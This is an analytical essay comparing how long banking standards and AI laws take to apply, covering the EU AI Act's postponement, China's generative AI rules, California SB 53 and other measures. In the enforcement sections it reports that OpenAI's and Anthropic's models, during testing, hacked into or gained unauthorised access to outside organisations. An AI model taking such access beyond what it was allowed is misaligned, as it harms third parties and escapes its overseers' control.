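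The table counts years from the day the authority settled the text or demand.

| Measure | Settled | Planned application | Actual application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives margin | Sept 2013 | Dec 2015 (2.2) | US and Japan Sept 2016 (3.0), EU Feb 2017 (3.4) |
| Solvency II | Nov 2009 | Nov 2012 (2.9) | Jan 2016 (6.1) |
| TLAC | Nov 2015 | Jan 2019 (3.1) | US Jan 2019 (3.1), EU June 2019 (3.6) |
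| Travel rule | June 2019 | No phase-in | Varies; most laws came after four years or more |
| Banks' cryptoassets | Dec 2022 | Jan 2025 (2.0) | Not in the US or UK (4.0 so far) |
| US stress test | May 2009 | Nov 2009 (0.5) | Nov 2009 (0.5) |
| EBA exercise | Dec 2011 | June 2012 (0.6) | June 2012 (0.6) |
| UK buffer cut | Mar 2020 | Same day (0) | Same day (0) |
| US leverage change | Nov 2025 | Apr 2026 (0.3) | Apr 2026 (0.3) |

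Basel's planned lag looks typical. The first three standards and the cryptoasset standard all had planned lags of between two and about three years, much like the Basel accords, although different bodies wrote them for different firms. Slippage ranged from nothing to more than three years, as it did for Basel. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they are no guide to how often each outcome occurs. But long delays also happen outside the Basel Committee, and Solvency II's happened with no foreign rival to wait for.

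### Why the fast ones were fast

In every fast case, an authority already had power over the firms and knew which firms they were. The American stress test covered 19 groups, and the leverage change covered eight. The EBA could only recommend, but national supervisors could compel the banks on its list. No parliament had to pass a law first. The measures were also simple. Each changed a number or set a target for a ratio that banks already reported, and none required a new computer system. A supervisor trying to apply the travel rule to DeFi has none of these advantages.

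Existing authority is not enough, however. The same American agencies have been able to apply the final Basel III package since 2017 and have not done so. Regulators also need a reason to act quickly, or little opposition to their doing so. The fear of a banking collapse gave them a reason in 2009 and 2011, and in 2025 the largest banks had been asking for the change.

Officials in a crisis work on whatever addresses it and postpone the rest, so emergencies don't speed up regulation in general. The pandemic led to same-day relief, but it also delayed the last steps of the margin rules and the whole final Basel package by a year. The short lags also leave out the time before the authorities acted. The American stress test came about a year and a half after the financial crisis began, and the EBA exercise came about two years after Greece's debts first alarmed investors.

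### Loosening and tightening

Of the fast measures, the two that took effect soonest after being decided both loosened a requirement. This could be a coincidence, but in two cases the same authority tightened and loosened the same rule.

Britain's countercyclical capital buffer is the clearer example of a rule that takes longer to tighten than to loosen. In December 2019 the Bank of England announced, with a year's notice, that the buffer would rise from 1% to 2%. In March 2020 it cut the buffer without notice. This difference is deliberate, since under Basel III authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead, while a cut can take effect immediately.

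The American leverage rule has a similar history. The agencies finalized the stricter version in April 2014 and applied it from January 2018, a gap of three years and nine months, compared with about four months for the looser version.

The asymmetry makes sense because a bank that has to hold more capital needs time to raise it. A bank that is allowed to hold less can do so whenever it likes, or not at all, so regulators do not need to give it time to prepare. The affected firms also have no motive to lobby for a later date.

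But this reasoning concerns only the time between the decision and the start, and does not show that authorities decide to loosen more quickly. In April 2018 two of the three US agencies proposed almost the same leverage formula that they adopted in 2025, but they never finalised the 2018 proposal. Counted from that first attempt, the relief took eight years. The EU's review of Solvency II, which on balance frees capital for insurers, began with a proposal in September 2021 and applies from January 2027. The review of the cryptoasset standard, where there is pressure for easier treatment, has gone on for a year without producing a draft. Tightening can also be quick in an emergency, as it was in the two recapitalisations.

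Two matched pairs are too few to estimate how much faster loosening is than tightening. Both come from countries with strong supervisors and a few large banks. Failed attempts at relief, like the one in 2018, also rarely appear in lists of fast rules. The evidence does support the narrower expectation that relief needs little or no lead time once an authority has decided on it, while a stricter requirement usually gets a year or more unless there is an emergency.

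Postponing a rule is a way of loosening it, and it takes less drafting than any other. The GHOS only had to change a date to delay the cryptoasset standard in 2024. Authorities can postpone a rule repeatedly, as the EU did with Solvency II, but a regulator that wants to bring a date forward has to persuade firms that have already planned around the later one.

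## AI rules so far, measured by the same dates

On 27 July 2026 the European Union postponed the largest part of its AI law, six days before that part was due to apply. Earlier parts of the law took effect on time. China, California and South Korea have each put AI rules into effect within about a year of finalizing the text, and China once did so in five weeks.

The AI laws do not implement an international standard, so agreement and domestic adoption happen on the same date, without the slow stage that separates them in banking. The closest banking equivalent is the time from a jurisdiction's final rule to its application, which was about six months for most of the EU's law on the final Basel III package. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, a few weeks after that law, and the Act's central duties will start more than three years after publication. But banks had known roughly what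 their law would require since 2017.

### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and allowed "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, on strict conditions. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes how, during the negotiations, the Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The legislators signed the final text on 13 June 2024, a little over three years after the proposal. It entered into force on 1 August but, as with the EU's bank rules, companies didn't have to do anything new on that date.

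The table counts months from entry into force. All the dates fall on the second day of the month.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Months | Start after the 2026 changes | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Feb 2025 | 6 | unchanged | 6 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Aug 2025 | 12 | unchanged | 12 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | Aug 2026 | 24 | unchanged | 24 |
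| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Aug 2026 | 24 | unchanged | 24 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Aug 2026 | 24 | Dec 2027 | 40 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Aug 2027 | 36 | Aug 2028 | 48 |

European Parliament Research puts the Act's full effect in 2028, but some exemptions last longer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, high-risk systems already used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, and AI components of certain large EU databases have until the end of that year. Full phase-in therefore comes six and a half years after the Act's text was final and almost ten years after it was proposed.

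Another exemption has no end date. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements. A firm that launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could still sell it in 2030, provided it makes no significant change to the design. AI products change often, so the exemption may matter less for them than for lifts. But postponing the start date by 16 months also extends the exemption to products launched during those months.

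### A year of duties without fines

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have been legally required to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. But the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until August 2026, so by the test applied to the bank rules, the AI rules did not bind for the first year.

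The Commission planned to rely that year on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported in August 2026, after the year had ended, that the panel had recently held its first meeting, so the panel can hardly have helped much.

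Several large developers were slow to publish the training-data summaries the Act requires, although the open-source platform Hugging Face had already published detailed templates, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In July 2026, weeks before the gap ended, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into Hugging Face on their own during security testing. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

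The enforcement date for the banned uses is harder to determine. The Act's chapter on fines applied from August 2025, so a member state that had an authority and a scale of penalties could in principle have punished a banned use from then. But many states had no such authority, and the Commission dates enforcement of the bans from August 2026.

### The AI Omnibus and the missing standards

The European Union postponed the original date in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. According to its preamble, the date was moved because technical standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. The preamble also states that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs more than could be justified.

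Standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. The company with the tool for ranking applicants must train it on sufficiently representative data and make it appropriately accurate. An engineer cannot tell from those words how many applicants over 50 the data should include, or what error rate is too high. A harmonised standard is supposed to supply that detail. A company that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies with the matching part of the law unless someone shows otherwise.

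The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, 14 months before the law they were to be based on was published. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the responsible committee to member states' officials, reports that the first deadline was April 2025 and that the Commission then moved it to August 2026, the month in which companies were supposed to start complying. In the presentation, the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of 2026.

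Even a standard delivered on 31 July 2026 would have come too late to be useful. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission has to review each standard before that standard can give companies the presumption of conformity. Companies then need time to redesign their products.

The committee attributed the delay to the technical difficulty of the subject, the effort of reaching consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established good practice to write down. In a later post, Smith also describes disputes within the committee over working methods and who could take part.

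In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to try to have the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the bodies would skip the final vote on any standard whose public consultation went well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). These shortcuts can make an already opaque process harder for outsiders to follow. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure that the drafting became more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

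The first standard, on company quality management, appeared in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. That was nearly three and a half years after the request and ten weeks after the high-risk duties would have started.

Member states were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for enforcement, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. They also approve the outside assessors who must check some systems before sale, mainly biometric ones and those built into regulated products.

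### Was the postponement necessary?

European Digital Rights and other campaign groups attacked the wider package that included the Omnibus as a rollback of people's digital rights. Their case against the delay has some force. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company can comply with the law by other means if it can justify them. The Act also allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver, but it had not done so. It had also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. On this view, the EU fell behind on its own work and gave companies the extra time, while job applicants and borrowers went without the protection they had been promised.

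The reply is that a duty protects people poorly when nobody knows how to meet it. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to devise a defensible way to comply, but a small one may guess wrong or leave the market. The results would have been judged by 27 national authorities, many of them barely set up, with no common standard.

The standards were in fact late, and the standards committee had forecast this before the Commission proposed any postponement, but lateness may not have been the only motive. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness as well as unclear rules. A Commission spokesman publicly ruled out a pause the same week, but the Commission proposed one on 19 November. Forecasters should give little weight to an official assurance that a date will hold when the documents needed to meet it do not yet exist.

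The Commission's proposal tied the start of the duties to the arrival of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and the governments dropped that link and made those the fixed start dates. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, which is quick for the EU, where the original Act took over three years. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises companies that the extension does not materially reduce their work. The Omnibus did narrow the rules in places, for instance by taking machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028.

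The new dates could also slip. The law firm noted in July that many of the standards and procedures were still being developed. But some preparation is now under way. The Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for assessing the effects on people's rights, which certain users of high-risk systems will need in December 2027.

The Omnibus also shows that the EU can tighten an AI rule quickly. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and the ban applied from 2 December, less than five months later. The ban needed no new standard, and hardly any company wanted to defend such systems in public.

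### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the office's powers escalate. The office can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, have the model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

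The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the recipients, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests went to more than 30 companies and dealt mostly with safety and copyright, according to the AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). They are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

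On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully" was exaggerated, because the EU had postponed the high-risk rules six weeks earlier.

The hardest case so far concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and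 what they had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). That month a group of policy organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further, with measures up to fines and removal from the market. By late November the Commission had still only requested information.

The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, enforcing the Act earlier would have made no difference. The crypto travel rule had a similar weakness, since it applied to firms but some of the activity took place without a firm involved.

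Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's 140 staff. Three months of letters is not slow compared with BCBS 239, under which supervisors were still mostly writing to banks years after the deadline. It is too early to tell whether the letters on AI will have any effect.

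### China's two quick rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The regulator and six other agencies settled the final version on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. Any company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

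The rule affected companies immediately. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, once it had approval. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. So a duty that involves an official assessment does not have to take years to apply.

China managed this partly because the regulator did the assessments itself and did not wait for a technical standard. The national standards committee published its detailed security requirements, including how to test a model's answers, only in February 2024. Until then, companies had to ask officials what they wanted. The rule also rested on existing laws on cybersecurity and data, so the legislature did not have to act. The agencies also softened the draft before they applied it. They exempted models not offered to the public and replaced a requirement that companies guarantee the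 accuracy of their training data with a requirement that they take effective steps to improve it.

The second rule requires labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, some visible to the user and some hidden in the file. Officials finalised it in March 2025, and it applied from 1 September. This time the government issued a mandatory technical standard alongside the rule, with the same start date. The EU's comparable duty to mark AI-generated content took effect just over two years after the signing of the Act, and generators already on the market had until December 2026 to comply.

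### American states

Of the laws from democracies among these cases, California's SB 53 became binding fastest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

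Three months was enough because the law mainly requires documents, and several of the companies had already promised to publish similar ones. For the same reasons, the law requires little new from a company that would have published its safety framework anyway. The company must keep publishing the framework and follow it, though it can now be sued if it does not.

The law also took longer than it appears to have taken. Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. The earlier bill would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Counted from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took almost two years, and the resulting law mostly requires transparency.

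New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law. The act is due to apply from 1 January 2027, about a year after she signed it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was closer to the EU's high-risk rules. It required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. It was to apply from February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they moved the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that applies from January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments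 and the general duty of care, but keeps duties to tell people when an automated system influences a decision about them and to explain unfavourable decisions.

State laws matter more than usual because Congress has not set comparable duties for frontier developers. Congress also declined to override the states in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December congressional leaders left a similar clause out of the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it gives companies a reason to doubt that the law will last. Banks, by contrast, complied early partly because their deadlines were credible.

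### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect as scheduled on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Operators of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care and hiring, must manage risks and keep a human in charge. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

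South Korea's government had the power to impose fines but announced that it would not use it for at least the first year. In the EU, the Commission had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models during the first year of their duties. The difference matters legally because the South Korean ministry could change its mind, but a company deciding what to spend on compliance in 2026 would have faced much the same situation in both places. Lawmakers can make a law apply on time by leaving the difficult part until enforcement begins.

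### An international treaty

The closest thing in AI to a Basel agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day.

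A signature only signals an intention. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It did not have five ratifications by the end of 2025, so it could not have entered into force before May 2026, two years after adoption.

Even once in force, the convention would bind only governments, not companies. Each government can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private firms or take other suitable measures. Unlike the Basel Committee's standards, the convention contains no numbers to copy into a rulebook and no planned application date. Ratifying an international agreement on AI is therefore an early step toward constraining developers.

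### Disclosure and proof

Most of the AI duties that started on time require a company to disclose something or to stop doing something. A developer can write and publish a safety framework in weeks, and an official can check that it exists by visiting a website. The provider of a high-risk system, however, has to show that the system is accurate and fair enough. That requires agreement on how to measure both and, in some cases, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. The provider may have to wait for the standards committee, the authority and the assessor, and any of them can be late.

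The EU's duties for general-purpose models fall in between. They include assessing risks, which is much harder than publishing a summary, yet they took effect on schedule. The Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details in a voluntary code of practice, rather than leaving them to CEN and CENELEC. The experts finished in July 2025, about nine months after they began. They were two months late, but the duties did not apply for another three weeks. The code covers a small number of developers and lets them choose many of their own methods, so it avoids much of what has delayed the CEN and CENELEC standards.

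Missing standards do not explain every delay. Colorado's law did not depend on a standards body, but it was delayed twice because businesses objected and legislators could not agree on a revision. High-risk rules also attract more opposition than rules for frontier developers because they cover far more companies, including banks, hospitals and ordinary employers. They also had the longest lead times, which gave opponents longer to organise. Two cases, the EU and Colorado, are not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

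Eight of the rules below started on the date first set for them. A single decision delayed both of the EU's high-risk rules, so they count as one observation for forecasting. The figures in brackets are years since the text was settled, counted from the signing of the law for most rules, from the National Assembly vote for South Korea, and from the signing of the original Act for Colorado.

| Rule | Settled | Planned application | Actual application | Power to penalise firms |
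|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU banned uses | June 2024 | Feb 2025 (0.6) | Feb 2025 (0.6) | Aug 2025 in principle (1.1), Aug 2026 in full (2.1) |
| EU general-purpose models | June 2024 | Aug 2025 (1.1) | Aug 2025 (1.1) | Aug 2026 (2.1) |
| EU chatbot and deepfake disclosure | June 2024 | Aug 2026 (2.1) | Aug 2026 (2.1) | Aug 2026 (2.1) |
| EU stand-alone high-risk | June 2024 | Aug 2026 (2.1) | Not before Dec 2027 (3.5) | Same as application |
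| EU high-risk in products | June 2024 | Aug 2027 (3.1) | Not before Aug 2028 (4.1) | Same as application |
| EU ban on sexual-image generators | July 2026 | Dec 2026 (0.4) | Dec 2026 (0.4) | Dec 2026 (0.4) |
| China generative AI | July 2023 | Aug 2023 (0.1) | Aug 2023 (0.1) | Aug 2023 (0.1) |
| China labelling | Mar 2025 | Sept 2025 (0.5) | Sept 2025 (0.5) | Sept 2025 (0.5) |
| California SB 53 | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 (0.3) | Jan 2026 (0.3) | Jan 2026 (0.3) |
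| New York RAISE Act | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 (1.0) | Not yet due | Same as application |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Feb 2026 (1.7) | Replaced; new law from Jan 2027 (2.6) | Same as application |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Dec 2024 | Jan 2026 (1.1) | Jan 2026 (1.1) | Jan 2026, but no fines until at least Jan 2027 (2.1) |
| Council of Europe convention | May 2024 | None set | Not before May 2026 (at least 2.0) | None under the treaty itself |

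## Whether the causes of delay in banking also operate in AI

Most AI rules now in force took effect within about a year of the final text, while most bank standards took two years or more. Whether the banking record is a useful guide to future AI rules depends on why the bank rules were slow.

People have drawn opposite lessons from that record. In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, urged political leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for dealing with AI. He called the cooperation among financial regulators "really remarkable" and credited it with keeping the financial system stable through a pandemic and two wars, according to the Financial Times (2024).

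The pessimistic lesson is that nobody can rely on international standards to restrain AI, because regulators take so long to agree. The Basel Committee met for more than 13 years before it agreed on its first capital accord, even though its members all wanted to prevent bank failures and could recognise one.

Both lessons can be right, because slow rules can still help if the important parts take effect before the next shock. Banks entered the pandemic with far more capital than they had in 2007, even though no country had yet applied the final Basel III package.

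The pessimistic lesson depends on an argument that people seldom spell out:

1. International bank standards took years to bind.
2. Identifiable causes produced the delay.
3. Those causes are present in AI.
4. Nothing in AI offsets them.
5. Therefore AI rules will take similarly long.

### Did bank standards take years?

International banking rules took years to apply, but how many years varied widely. In the United States, the EU and Japan, just over half of the earlier Basel rules applied roughly on schedule, usually two to three years after agreement, but a few came at least three years late. A forecast that AI rules will take "similarly long" is therefore unclear unless the forecaster says whether the comparison is with the rules that were on schedule or the ones that were late.

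The premise also applies only to international standards that each country must write into its own rules. Supervisors who used powers they already had, as American supervisors did in the 2009 stress test, got results within months.

*Financial Reporting And Operational Decisions In Response To Proposed Regulation* (2019) found that banks affected by Basel III also altered their business models and made strategic changes to their financial reporting before the rules became law. A change in reporting can make a bank look better prepared without making it safer, so this early response is weaker evidence of early compliance than the rise in capital ratios.

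### What the studies of delay found

Researchers have tested the causes of delay by comparing countries that had to implement the same rules. Mitchell (2021), in *The Power of Delay*, started from the fact that companies in some countries mostly borrow from banks, while in others they rely more on selling shares and bonds. A government whose economy depends on bank loans has to look after its banks whether or not they lobby. Political scientists call this influence structural power, as distinct from the instrumental power that firms gain by lobbying.

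Mitchell assembled data on when the Basel Committee's members implemented the components of Basel III between 2011 and 2019. Countries with bank-based financial systems implemented the components that favoured their banks faster, and the unfavourable ones more slowly. But countries that depend heavily on banks probably also have well-connected bank lobbies, so it is hard to be sure how much of the effect comes from the structure of the financial system rather than from lobbying.

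Koetter, Krause and Tonzer (2017), in *Delay Determinants of European Banking Union Implementation*, looked at a later stage. For three EU banking directives, they measured how many months after the deadline each of the 28 member states told the European Commission that it had written the directive into national law.

| Directive | Deadline | Average delay (months) | Longest delay (months) | Still late in June 2016 |
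|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers, pay and governance | Dec 2013 | 13.1 | 29.7 | Belgium |
| Handling of failing banks | Dec 2014 | 9.5 | 17.7 | Belgium, Poland, Slovenia |
| Deposit insurance | July 2015 | 5.4 | 12.2 | Belgium, Poland |

The averages are slightly too low, because the researchers could count delays for the countries in the last column only up to June 2016. Even if Belgium and Poland had each needed another year for the deposit insurance directive, its average would rise by less than a month.

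They then compared the delays with 31 characteristics of the countries' banking systems, existing regulation, and politics and institutions, one at a time. They concluded that the existing regulatory and institutional framework mattered most. For example, countries whose supervisors already had strong powers to order early corrections at weak banks adopted the capital directive sooner, by about a month for each point on a six-point scale. The structure of the banking system explained little, and countries with more banks were, if anything, faster.

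Some political factors were associated with longer delays. Delay on the capital directive was 2.4 months longer for each additional party in parliament, adjusted for the parties' sizes. Countries with many government-owned banks were more likely to be among the slowest quarter on the other two directives.

These results are suggestive at best. The main table contains 93 regressions, of which 16 pass a loose test of statistical significance. About nine would pass by chance if none of the characteristics mattered. The most consistent finding is that countries with larger deposit insurance funds were faster on all three directives, but one country, whose fund was worth 61% of bank assets when the average was 3%, probably accounts for most of that result. Some findings on regulation are also in the opposite direction, since countries that restricted banks' activities more were slower on the capital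 directive.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mitchell found that the structure of the financial system affects delay, and Koetter and colleagues mostly did not, most likely because they measured different decisions. A member of the Basel Committee decides for itself when to adopt a standard and how closely to follow it, so it has plenty of room to protect its banks. By the time an EU state has to transpose a directive, the EU has already settled the content and the deadline. Koetter and colleagues suggest that lobbying may have its effect earlier, during the drafting, so that the remaining delay depends on how much national law has to change and how well the administration works.

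How the rules were grouped may also matter. Mitchell separated components that banks liked from those they disliked, whereas an EU directive bundles many measures together. If banks want some of those measures sooner and others later, the two effects can cancel out. EU countries are also alike in relying heavily on banks, so comparing them is a poor test of that reliance's effects.

The two studies are therefore fairly compatible. Firms' importance to the economy seems to affect whether and in what form a country adopts a rule, while legal and administrative capacity affects how long the paperwork takes afterwards. A third study, *What drives Basel III implementation?*, compared 20 countries using the Basel Committee's progress reports. Countries with strong banks, credible governments and stable politics had made more progress, perhaps because a rule requires little change where most banks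 already meet it.

All three studies can explain why one country is later than another, but not a delay common to all countries. If every country waits two years because the Committee planned it that way, or because they are all watching the United States, a comparison between countries will not reveal the reason. Koetter and colleagues found no significant link between a state's delay and its neighbours', but those states were already legally bound to act. The best evidence on the common part of the delay is the reason the rule-makers gave when they set the dates, which was that banks needed time to raise capital, build systems and gather data.

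The second premise is therefore broadly sound. The causes of the delay can be identified, but nobody has measured how much of it each one produced.

### Which of these causes are present in AI

Several causes of delay in banking clearly also operate in AI. Governments have already postponed AI rules because technical standards were late and because legislators could not agree on how strict to be. They also worry about losing business to countries with looser rules, a worry that also delayed the market-risk rules in banking.

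The causes that Koetter and colleagues identified should be stronger in AI than in banking. The fastest countries in their study already had supervisors with relevant powers. Most countries have never supervised AI developers and have few officials who could. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes regulators that mostly rely on what developers choose to tell them. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years. By comparison, industry estimates put the large cloud companies' investment at $527 billion for 2026.

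The EU's AI Office has since gained the power to demand information from developers, but its staff is still small.

Mitchell's mechanism may also apply to AI. Hernández de Cos (2026) said in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements, that the five largest technology companies would spend over a trillion dollars on AI across 2025 and 2026. He warned that a pullback in this investment could turn the boom into a bust and that a fall in share prices could spread through household spending. A government that shares this fear has a reason to protect AI companies even if they never lobby. This extends Mitchell's argument beyond the evidence, since an economy can survive a fall in AI investment more easily than a collapse of its banks. If this holds, governments will be quick to adopt rules that AI companies like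 and slow to adopt rules the companies dislike.

Banks got long phase-ins mainly because they had to raise capital without cutting off their borrowers. This important cause of delay is largely absent in AI. A developer that has to test a model before release does not need to raise capital first, and the testing does not reduce lending. There is therefore much less reason for phase-ins as long as Basel III's.

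But developers still need to build systems and methods, especially where a rule requires them to prove that a model is safe. For such rules, the closer comparison in banking is BCBS 239, the principles on risk data that most large banks failed to meet in full for years after the deadline. The third premise is therefore partly true, and how true depends on what the rule requires.

### What AI lacks that banking had

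There are also obstacles in AI that bank regulators did not face, and most of them affect the time before an agreement.

No body like the Basel Committee exists for AI. The closest equivalent is the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the institutes already collaborate on research and joint testing, and have agreements with leading developers that give them access other institutions lack. But most of the institutes can only advise, while the agencies represented on the Basel Committee can write or enforce bank rules. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving the institutes formal powers in a crisis.

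AI also has no agreed measure of risk. Supervisors in Tokyo and Frankfurt can calculate roughly the same capital ratio from a bank's accounts. Lawmakers regulating AI have mostly used the amount of computation in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26. Training computation resembles a bank's total assets more than its capital ratio, because it measures how large a model is rather than how well its developer has controlled the danger.

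This obstacle is not permanent. Bank supervisors had no common measure of liquidity in early 2009 either. Developing and applying one took about six years, with an experienced committee working on the problem and banks able to supply the data.

The rivalry between the United States and China is probably the largest obstacle. American pressure helped produce the 1988 accord, partly because US banks were competing with Japanese banks that held less capital. Japan, however, was an ally. China later joined the Basel Committee and had its Basel III capital rules ready on time, so rivalry alone need not prevent cooperation. But some officials in both countries hope AI will give their country a lasting strategic advantage, which no government expected from weakly capitalised banks.

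Checking compliance would also be harder in AI than in banking, where the Basel Committee's reviewers compare published rules and investors can read banks' accounts. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They also argue that the United States has little incentive to restrain its own industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home.

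These are reasons to expect a long wait for an international agreement that limits what developers may build. They matter much less for domestic law. China put its generative AI rules into effect without waiting to see what the United States would do, and California also adopted AI rules without waiting for China.

### What might make AI rules faster

The small number of frontier developers should reduce delay, since the fast financial measures shared, among other things, a short list of known firms. Hernández de Cos attributes the concentration in AI to high fixed costs and large economies of scale, which favour a few giant firms in a handful of places (the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands).

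Two things weaken this advantage. It applies only to rules for developers, while the high-risk rules that the EU postponed cover employers, hospitals and banks. And once others have downloaded a model's weights, a government can no longer control the model through its developer, so a late rule may bind the developer but not apply to many of the copies.

Governments can act faster with national-security powers than through ordinary regulation. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and all the restrictions took effect within two weeks of being released. No international standard or new act of Congress preceded them. But a new administration can drop such rules just as quickly. In January 2025 the department issued a broader rule that also covered exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply,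 but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Export controls also regulate who can obtain a technology. To make a domestic developer test a model or delay its release, officials would have to apply these controls beyond that purpose or find another legal power.

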